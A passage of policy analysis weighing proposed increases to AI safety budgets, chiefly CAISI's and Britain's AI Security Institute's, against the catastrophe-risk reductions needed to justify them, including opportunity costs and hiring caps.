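Impatient_Longtermist compares the estimate of $100 million in worldwide safety spending with Jones's results and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The multiple depends on Jones's model, in which the best budget at a 1% risk is zero once the periods match. Even a reliable multiple would not show what the next $100 million would buy, since a country can spend far too little in total and still receive many proposals that are not worth funding.

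Obernolte's amendment would raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million a year. To justify its cost, each year's additional $90 million would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 7 million. The House bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, and Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the cap. If CAISI could find useful work for only $40 million of the $100 million, the rest would be wasted. Lifting the cap might do more good than adding money.

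Increasing CAISI's funding could make a catastrophe more likely. CAISI's aims include spreading AI through the economy, which could attract investors to the industry and speed up research. The proposed increase of $17 million for 2027 would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 38 million. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, making rapid progress more likely by 1 in 1.5 million would cancel that benefit.

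A department with a fixed budget also has to compare each project with whatever it would displace. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings £8 of net benefits in the long run. To match that return, Britain's AI Security Institute would have to lower the probability of catastrophe over a decade by about 1 in 14,000, compared with 1 in 125,000 to break even. The 1 in 14,000 requirement is probably too strict, because £8 is an average and the research that would actually be cut is likely to return less.

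The best candidates for extra money are measures with effects that can be estimated, such as the safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics, which are worth about $440 million a year to Americans on a narrow count. If CAISI used its extra $17 million to test whether those safeguards work, the testing would need to secure about 4% of that benefit to cover its cost. The request also covers analysing Chinese models, and spending the $17 million on that would need a separate justification.
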